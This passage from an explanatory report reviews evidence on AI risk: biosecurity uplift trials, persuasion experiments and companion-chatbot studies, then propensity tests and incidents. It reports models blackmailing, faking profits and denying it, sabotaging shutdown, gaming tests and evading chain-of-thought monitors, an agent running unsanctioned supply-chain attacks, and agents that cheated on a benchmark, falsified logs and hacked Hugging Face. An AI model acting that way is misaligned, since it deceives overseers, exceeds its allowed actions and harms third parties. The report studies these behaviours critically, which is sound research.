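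Almost nobody had expected so few successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts reported by Hong's team amount to about 9 successes without chatbots and 21 with them. The team had planned for 14 and 31, a gap that a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

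To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. In outline, it says that

log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of the chatbot on that task

where the last term applies only to the chatbot group. The model assumes that the chatbot's effects on different tasks resemble one another, so tasks that many people completed help to estimate the effect on tasks that few completed. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that a chatbot multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices could do a task without a chatbot, about 28 per cent could do it with one, but the true figure might be as low as 15 or as high as 52. The model puts the probability that chatbots help at all at 85.5 per cent. Hong's team turned to this analysis after seeing how few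 people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a comparison planned in advance.

Other results also suggest that chatbots helped modestly. On the cell task, 53 of the 77 chatbot users succeeded, compared with 42 of the other 76, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success on this task was statistically significant. But the researchers tested four tasks separately. If chatbots made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one result would still look significant about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^4). The chatbot group's lead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked is stronger evidence. Chatbots seem to have helped people start tasks and get further with them, even if they didn't help them finish.

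### Bad hands or bad advice?

The trial is often read as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, that is, know-how that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this reading, since a video can show how to hold a pipette. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, better chatbots won't remove it soon.

But the chatbots also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the DNA task, they frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that wrong advice was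 common and that a 2026 model did better where the 2025 models had failed. This is worrying because developers can correct bad advice by training a better model. But the analysis was not a second trial, so it doesn't show that novices given the better answers would have finished the task.

SecureBio has also disputed that tacit knowledge is a safeguard. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim. Hong's team had expected that keeping cells alive would be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the group without chatbots managed it. The other core tasks, however, were much harder than expected.

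A third possibility is that novices don't know how to get good answers out of a chatbot. Two fifths of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. On virology knowledge questions, novices with chatbots scored 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times, while the latest models answering alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. But participants in the trial who used their chatbots more did no better at the cell task.

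Chatbots help much more with desk work than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Somebody planning an attack needs to do both kinds of work, and the laboratory work may stop them.

No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated the test with 2026 models. The closest is a small desk exercise by the AI company Reflection, in which novices used either its Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift", and gives the small sample and a large outlier as reasons for caution. Those are good reasons not to claim that one model is more dangerous than the other, but they don't show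 that both are harmless. The report also says that Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

Trials are slow, so they lag behind the models. A co-author of the 2025 trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and that AI companies released four frontier models while it was running. The co-author proposes a new trial about every six months, but adds that a trial with experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no standard way to score new research. This difficulty leaves a large gap in the evidence, because skilled people may gain more from a chatbot than novices do.

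The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all of that in secret, with a dangerous virus. But the participants had only 156 hours and no homework, while an attacker could keep trying for years. It is also uncomfortable that five people finished the core tasks using only the web. If novices are very unlikely to succeed today, multiplying their chances by 1.4 would still leave success very unlikely. But a single success could start a pandemic, and a trial of 153 people is too small to reveal much about the one novice in a thousand with unusual talent and patience.

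### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that AI will be able to cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", according to IBTimes Australia. He was talking about future systems, and researchers can't run a trial of that outcome. But they can test whether today's chatbots persuade people, and whether they do it better than professional persuaders.

The largest test is by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued for a position in conversation, and the participants rated the statement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and compared the final ratings with those of people who had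 no such conversation.

Opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average set-up and by almost 12 with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. These figures measure how far opinion moved, not how many people changed sides. A 12-point shift takes someone from disagreeing to agreeing if they start at 45, but not if they start at 10. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the model had written.

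Tailoring arguments to each person, the subject of much public worry about AI, added less than half a point on average in these experiments. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Developers' safeguards on their largest models would therefore not stop someone from training a small model to be persuasive.

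The more persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every feature chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be false.

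The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors are probably a side effect of producing many claims quickly. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that developers could make a persuasive chatbot more honest without making it less persuasive. It is less clear that they would, because participants in a later study could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

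### Chatbots against champions

The later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who held text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation.

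| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | Research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
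| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 points |

Coaching produced no statistically significant improvement, even though the debaters could replay their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at each point. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster, rather than from any special insight into people. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did only as well as the coached debaters. It might therefore lose much of its lead in spoken conversation, where it couldn't deliver 300 words at once, but nobody has tested this at the same scale. The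 human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared answers, as a real campaign worker could.

In the last of the four experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI's reported advantage changed from nearly threefold in an earlier version of the paper to more than threefold in the November version.

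The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of about 15 pence is well established. Most of the gap came from donors giving more; the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI. The canvassers normally work by speaking to people, so typing was perhaps not a fair test of their skill.

### Would it work outside an experiment?

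The persuasive effects in these experiments faded over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in the later study, most of whom had held their conversations about ten months earlier. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Five months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

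If people lost 60 per cent of the remaining change in opinion every month, only 0.01 per cent of the original change would be left after ten months. The participants kept about 15 per cent, so some of the change apparently lasts, though the two studies used different people and models. A campaign may not need even that much of the change to last if it can reach voters in the last week before an election. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect, but neither study tested this.

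Getting people to listen is probably the greater difficulty. Participants were survey workers who had agreed to take part for money, and the conversations in the later study lasted 14 minutes on average. They did not leave at the first opportunity, which suggests some interest, but most people don't spend an evening arguing about housing policy with a stranger. Suppose a campaign persuaded one voter in 20 to have such a conversation. Average opinion across the electorate would move by

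0.05 × 13 = 0.65 points

on the day, and by about 0.1 points ten months later. That could matter in a very close vote, and it is a long way from chaos.

The calculation would be different for a company that already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a developer that slanted its model's answers wouldn't need to recruit anyone. The effect per conversation would presumably be smaller, since most users are asking about something else, but the influence would be hard for outsiders to notice and for voters to avoid.

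Nobody argued the other side in these experiments, whereas real campaigns have opponents. If both sides used equally good AI on the same voters, the two effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even then power could shift to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Voters would also hear false claims from both sides. And the effects can cancel out only if someone argues the other side, which nobody does when a fraudster asks a victim for money or an AI system tries to get an employee to reveal a password.

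The experiments weaken the general argument that skilled people are already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly against anyone's interests, and neither is changing one's mind about a tax. For Hinton's claim to come true, AI would have to get people to do things that are harmful or dangerous. Testing this directly in an experiment would be unethical, so the evidence is likely to come from fraud and other real cases.

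### Loneliness and dependence

A chatbot could also influence people without arguing for anything if they came to prefer its company, as Kulveit and colleagues feared. Reports of individual users in crisis can't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it, so a few groups have run trials.

The best-known trial comes from researchers at MIT and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

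The trial's most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. On this point, the trial's evidence is no stronger than an ordinary survey's. Every participant also had a chatbot, so the trial can compare voice with text but can't show whether either is better or worse than no chatbot.

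*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier experiment, shows why that missing group matters. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, who had no such sessions. Without this group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement. The chatbot users were still less lonely than the control group on most days, which suggests that the chatbot helped in the short term. However, the analysis included only people who completed all seven days, and those who found the sessions depressing may have dropped out.

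A later trial is stronger in this respect, though smaller than the MIT one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play games without AI. After three weeks, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social lives on average. People who thought of it as more human reported a larger effect on their relationships, but again, how they thought of it was not randomly assigned.

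An average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a few people and benefits to others. If one user in a thousand became badly dependent, a trial with 1,000 participants would have a 37 per cent chance of including no such users (0.999^1000), while a service with 100 million users would have about 100,000. A trial of a few weeks is also much shorter than a typical friendship. The loss of influence that Kulveit's team describes would take years and involve whole societies, and researchers cannot randomly assign half a country to grow up with AI companions.

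## Experiments on deception and disobedience

A capable and persuasive chatbot is most worrying if it might use those abilities for something nobody asked it to do. Researchers look for this tendency with propensity tests. In a typical test, they place a model in a fictional company, with invented staff and emails, and give it a goal and some tools that act on a simulation. The model can reach the goal only by doing something its developers would forbid, such as lying to a supervisor, and the researchers count how often it does so.

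A model can have a dangerous tendency without the ability to act on it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that tries to avoid shutdown but may not know how to reach the relevant commands.

### What researchers knew in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) predates most of these tests. Rose Hadshar wrote it for AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers.

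She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. OpenAI, for example, had trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored best by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. One database listed more than 70 such cases, none of them catastrophic.

There was much weaker evidence that systems learn a wrong goal in training and then pursue it elsewhere. The few examples were harmless and could be interpreted in several ways. Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. Larger language models and those with more training on human ratings were more likely to write that they wanted power or wanted to avoid shutdown, but these were only statements.

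Hadshar called the evidence concerning but inconclusive. She thought nobody could be very confident that the risk was large or that there was none. She interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk and no sceptics. This makes the lack of examples of power-seeking more credible, because people who worry about it were the most likely to know of one. Several of them relied mainly on theory rather than examples.

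### Staged temptations

By 2025 there were plenty of examples of deception and disobedience by AI models, nearly all of them staged. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model managed a share portfolio for a struggling company and received an insider tip. When its manager later asked for a report, the model sometimes hid that it had traded on the tip. It had written in its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before its answer, that it couldn't admit to this.

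The best-known scenario comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and his co-authors. A model handling email at a fictional company was due to be replaced, and read in a message that an employee was having an affair with a colleague. In some runs, it blackmailed the employee. In related scenarios, models leaked confidential information. Models misbehaved more often when they were under threat or when their goals conflicted with the company's.

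This was the kind of example that Hadshar could not find. But Lynch's team adjusted the scenes to bring out such behaviour, and listed the adjustments. The rate of blackmail in the finished scene is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone at a real company.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models in charge of a company's accounts. They told each model that it would be dismissed for repeated losses and that its work might not be fully monitored. The model then had to report to the board on five years of figures. The table shows how many of five runs ended in a faked profit.

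| Year | Company's result | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | Loss | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | Loss | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | Loss | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the three bad years, the models faked 31 of 60 reports, and they did it more often as the losses continued. They also overwrote the original figures 23 times. Afterwards, three of the four models denied changing the data even when the researchers pointed to the evidence.

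Each model was run only five times, and four fakes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The contrast between good and bad years also doesn't show that the threat of dismissal caused the fraud, because a profitable company has no need to fake a profit. Comparing bad years with and without the threat would show whether the threat made a difference.

Lu's team also wrote 1,000 short scenarios with two options, one ethical and one that saved the model but harmed other people. They asked 20 models for two answers to each, one public and one reflecting a hidden "inner thought". GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5 and 2.9 per cent, and it refused to choose in about a third of cases.

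The private answers are weak evidence of the models' real preferences, because asking for a public thought and a secret one strongly encourages a model to write a character with something to hide. One of the smaller Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, choosing the harmful option 25.3 per cent of the time in public and 1.3 per cent in private. If private answers revealed real preferences, this model would be pretending to be worse than it is, which is hard to believe.

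Lu and colleagues have better evidence from inside the models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that they associate with self-preservation, and adjusting this pattern changed how often a model misbehaved. This suggests that the pattern contributes to the behaviour, although the name "self-preservation" is the researchers' own.

### Refusing to switch off

In theory, almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, so shutdown is an obvious test. Schlatter and his co-authors gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

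Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated further and found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task, according to *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on standards of evidence in this field. A model told both to solve maths problems and to allow a shutdown has to put one instruction first, and it can choose the maths without caring about its own survival.

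The explanation affects the remedy. Clearer instructions should fix a misunderstanding, but they would do much less about a system whose goal was to keep running. For the person trying to stop it, a model that ignores a shutdown order to finish its task is as much of a problem as one that does so to preserve itself, and someone giving that order in an emergency may not word it carefully.

### An attack nobody asked for

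On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra, not yet publicly released, carried out a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The targets were outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

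Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain this behavior, because Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, an improvement on its predecessors, which never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor could have refused. But many companies use agents so that nobody has to answer such questions, and a model that takes a vague reply as consent would be dangerous at those companies.

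The gap between the models may partly reflect skill. The figures include only completed attacks, so an older model that tried and failed would count as well behaved. OpenAI concluded from its own alignment tests that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, since a model can improve on average but get worse in one kind of situation, and the risk of catastrophe depends more on the worst situation than on the average.

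AISI found that information from earlier incidents was useful for assessing how a model behaves. Using this information is a sensible way to check whether an old failure could happen again. As AISI acknowledges, evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and nobody has a good method for that yet.

### The comparison with talking apes

Some of the sharpest criticism of this research came from Summerfield's team at AISI. Their paper compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978, researchers thought they were close to talking with other species.

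The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to prove that apes could learn language, and he recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. Terrace's analysis ended most of the funding for ape-language research.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, don't make clear what would count as evidence for or against scheming, and use words that assume the models have motives. People who expect to find a dangerous machine may then think they have found one, as Washoe's admirers thought they had found a conversational partner.

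In an often-cited experiment, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it at all costs because nothing else mattered. The models then learned that their developers wanted something different, and some disabled an oversight mechanism. This result is hard to interpret because those models may have been scheming or may have taken an emphatic instruction literally.

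A model's chain of thought doesn't settle such questions, because it isn't a complete record of why the model acts. In one study, researchers added a simple hint about the right answer to exam questions, and models often changed their answers to match. The models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases.

Gupta and colleagues at ETH Zurich checked some of the tools used to study deception in AI models. One was a set of test scenarios whose scoring reportedly agreed with human judgement 97.1 per cent of the time. In 18 per cent of the scenarios, the prompt lacked the facts needed to determine the truth. They also tested deception detectors that read a model's internal activity. These often flagged honest text as deceptive, including sarcasm and translations of a liar's words.

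Their main proposal is to match claims to evidence. A behavioural claim is that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain set-up. A functional claim is that the behaviour reliably causes harm in realistic conditions. A causal claim is about why the model behaves that way, and needs experiments that rule out other explanations, such as role-play. The blackmail study supports a behavioural claim, but someone who cites it as proof that models want to survive is making a causal claim.

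Defenders of the research argue that if a company says its model would never blackmail anyone, a single case refutes the claim, however contrived the scene, and a control group would add little. They also argue that early studies have to look for odd behaviour before anyone can measure it properly. Gupta's team accepts exploratory studies as long as researchers label them as such. Defenders find a word like "deception" a convenient shorthand, and the critics would keep it if each study defined it.

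The most serious reply is that calls for more evidence can delay action for too long. They delayed rules on ozone-depleting chemicals long after the harm was apparent, and a catastrophe might leave no time to collect more evidence. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They object only to describing uncertain findings as settled, which would damage safety researchers' credibility when they most need it. This seems right, and it leaves the two sides little to disagree about in practice. Summerfield's team also says it takes the risks seriously and wants better methods for that reason.

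AI models also misbehave in tests that were not designed to trap them. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Cheating is much less serious than blackmail, but the objection that the scenarios are contrived applies less to it.

### Changing one feature at a time

In April 2026 another team, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, mostly from AISI, tried to address these criticisms in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 scenes in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one of them recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter receives a security alert about AI.

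The researchers varied 12 features of the scenes independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they ought to matter to a system with goals of its own. These included whether the model's goal conflicted with people's wishes, whether it faced replacement, and whether misbehaving would actually achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and general instructions on how to behave. In outline, the statistical model is

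P(misbehaviour) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and scene, and each c is the effect of one feature. If c is 0.69, the feature doubles the odds, which would raise a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and 50 per cent to 67 per cent. Measuring changes avoids the main weakness of the blackmail figures, because the researchers don't have to assume that the rate in an artificial scene applies elsewhere.

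A simple comparison can still mislead. If researchers keep adjusting a scene that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because they tuned every other detail with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To reduce it, they tuned their scenes on random combinations of features and random models. The scenes needed tuning because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour at all, which is fairly reassuring.

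One study collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with people's wishes, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 features could explain, and this share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

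More capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts over goals. In the scenario with the largest effect, recent Claude models failed to send an urgent email that the user had requested, often because they first asked the user for clarification. The researchers call such behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because a model may have harmless reasons for it.

If the models were scheming to protect themselves, they should have misbehaved more when misbehaving would work. In these scenes, whether it would work made little difference. This is weak evidence that the models were responding to the drama of the situation rather than planning for a result. But the threats and conflicts often filled several paragraphs, while the clues about what would work were subtler, so the models may have missed them.

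### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a problem even for well-controlled experiments. In an earlier study, models shown transcripts could distinguish tests from real conversations with high accuracy. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result.

A model that recognises a test could bias the result in either direction. It might behave well because training has rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests, or misbehave because it treats the scene as a game in which the aim is to attack. Suppose a model recognises half of its runs as tests and misbehaves in 29.2 per cent of all runs. If it misbehaves only when it recognises the test, its misbehaviour rate in situations it believes are real is zero. If it misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise the test, that rate is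 58.4 per cent.

Researchers can count the runs in which a model writes about being tested, but not those in which it reacts to signs of a test without mentioning them. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could consistently read, the most recent Claude models mentioned tests most often. Threats and conflicts, which the researchers had expected to reveal that a scenario was a test, each at most roughly doubled the odds that a model would mention one. Removing them would therefore probably not be enough to make a scenario seem real.

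Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read it, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. This is evidence of an ability rather than a tendency, but it means that a chain of thought with no sign of misbehavior offers only limited reassurance.

Good results should therefore be read as cautiously as bad ones. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), added six days after publication, warns that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. It adds that readers should interpret the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because other agents had already broken into real systems.

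### Bad behaviour learned in training

The experiments described so far put a finished model into a tempting situation. Others change a model's training and look for effects on the rest of its behavior. In 2025 Betley and his co-authors trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. The same year, MacDiarmid and co-authors reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more widely. Their experiment is closer to ordinary practice, since developers routinely reward models for passing coding tests.

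The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In Betley's study, the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers in several ways, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which model did the scoring and how they counted borderline cases.

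A small Llama model also gave misaligned answers after training on harmless but peculiar text. It did so 5.88 per cent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52 per cent of the time after training on toilet themes. Some misalignment that seems to come from learning malice may therefore be a side effect of any odd training.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) allows for this by comparing each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. For one prompt, the model had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

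Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 models with downloadable parameters showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. It appeared late, after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and preserved at least 90 per cent of the skill. In the other two, it preserved 75 and 87 per cent. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

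They accept that the effect is real but dispute that it is a general and unforeseeable danger of training a model on a narrow task. Their advice is useful and easy to apply for developers who adapt existing models. Their findings are less reassuring about frontier models, because susceptibility rose with size and the two consistently affected models were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Early stopping also works only if a test can detect the misalignment, and a model that recognises the test may not show the misalignment.

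It is also unclear whether the advice applies to cheating. Schreiber and Goldstein could stop once a model had learned to write insecure code, because further training gained them little. Companies keep training on problems with checkable answers for as long as the model improves, so stopping early would mean giving up abilities they want to sell. They can instead fix the tasks that reward cheating, if they notice the cheating before the model learns from it.

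## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

Rewarded cheating seems to have contributed to the most serious incident so far, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers produced with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

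The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the period they could investigate, could remove non-public information from their report, and had cut off access to the model behind most of the attack. Their account is good evidence of what the agents did in one week, though it does not cover how well OpenAI handled the incident.

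### What the agents were supposed to do

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a break-in worked. The instructions allowed no other method. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

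ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

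Agents could install software from an internal store of packages, and some discovered they could also leave messages there by creating and naming folders. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including login details, hacking tools, questions and work assignments. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

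Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat by calculating the correct flag for any task. METR understands that they could have submitted the flag and received full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to make a cheat look legitimate. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their own logs, and find out how the scoring program worked.

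### From cheating to a break-in

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other runs of the test. On 10 July one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the web. The next day agents used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part altogether, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, who soon joined in. Some coordinated the work and assigned parts of it to others.

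In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access in several. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers, read some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

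METR concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. About 60 per cent cited the scorer as their main reason, and about 30 per cent cited solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for answers. METR's explanation is more convincing, because many agents had already concluded that their own task had no solution.

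However, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the agents by motive and had no time to check the results carefully. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents whose transcripts it read. The figures also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which is known to have gaps.

### Who noticed?

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut off the agents on 13 July. Most of the leading agents had already stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and had told the police without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's (2026) summary of OpenAI's report notes that OpenAI didn't know either.

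OpenAI could have found out sooner, but it missed some warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
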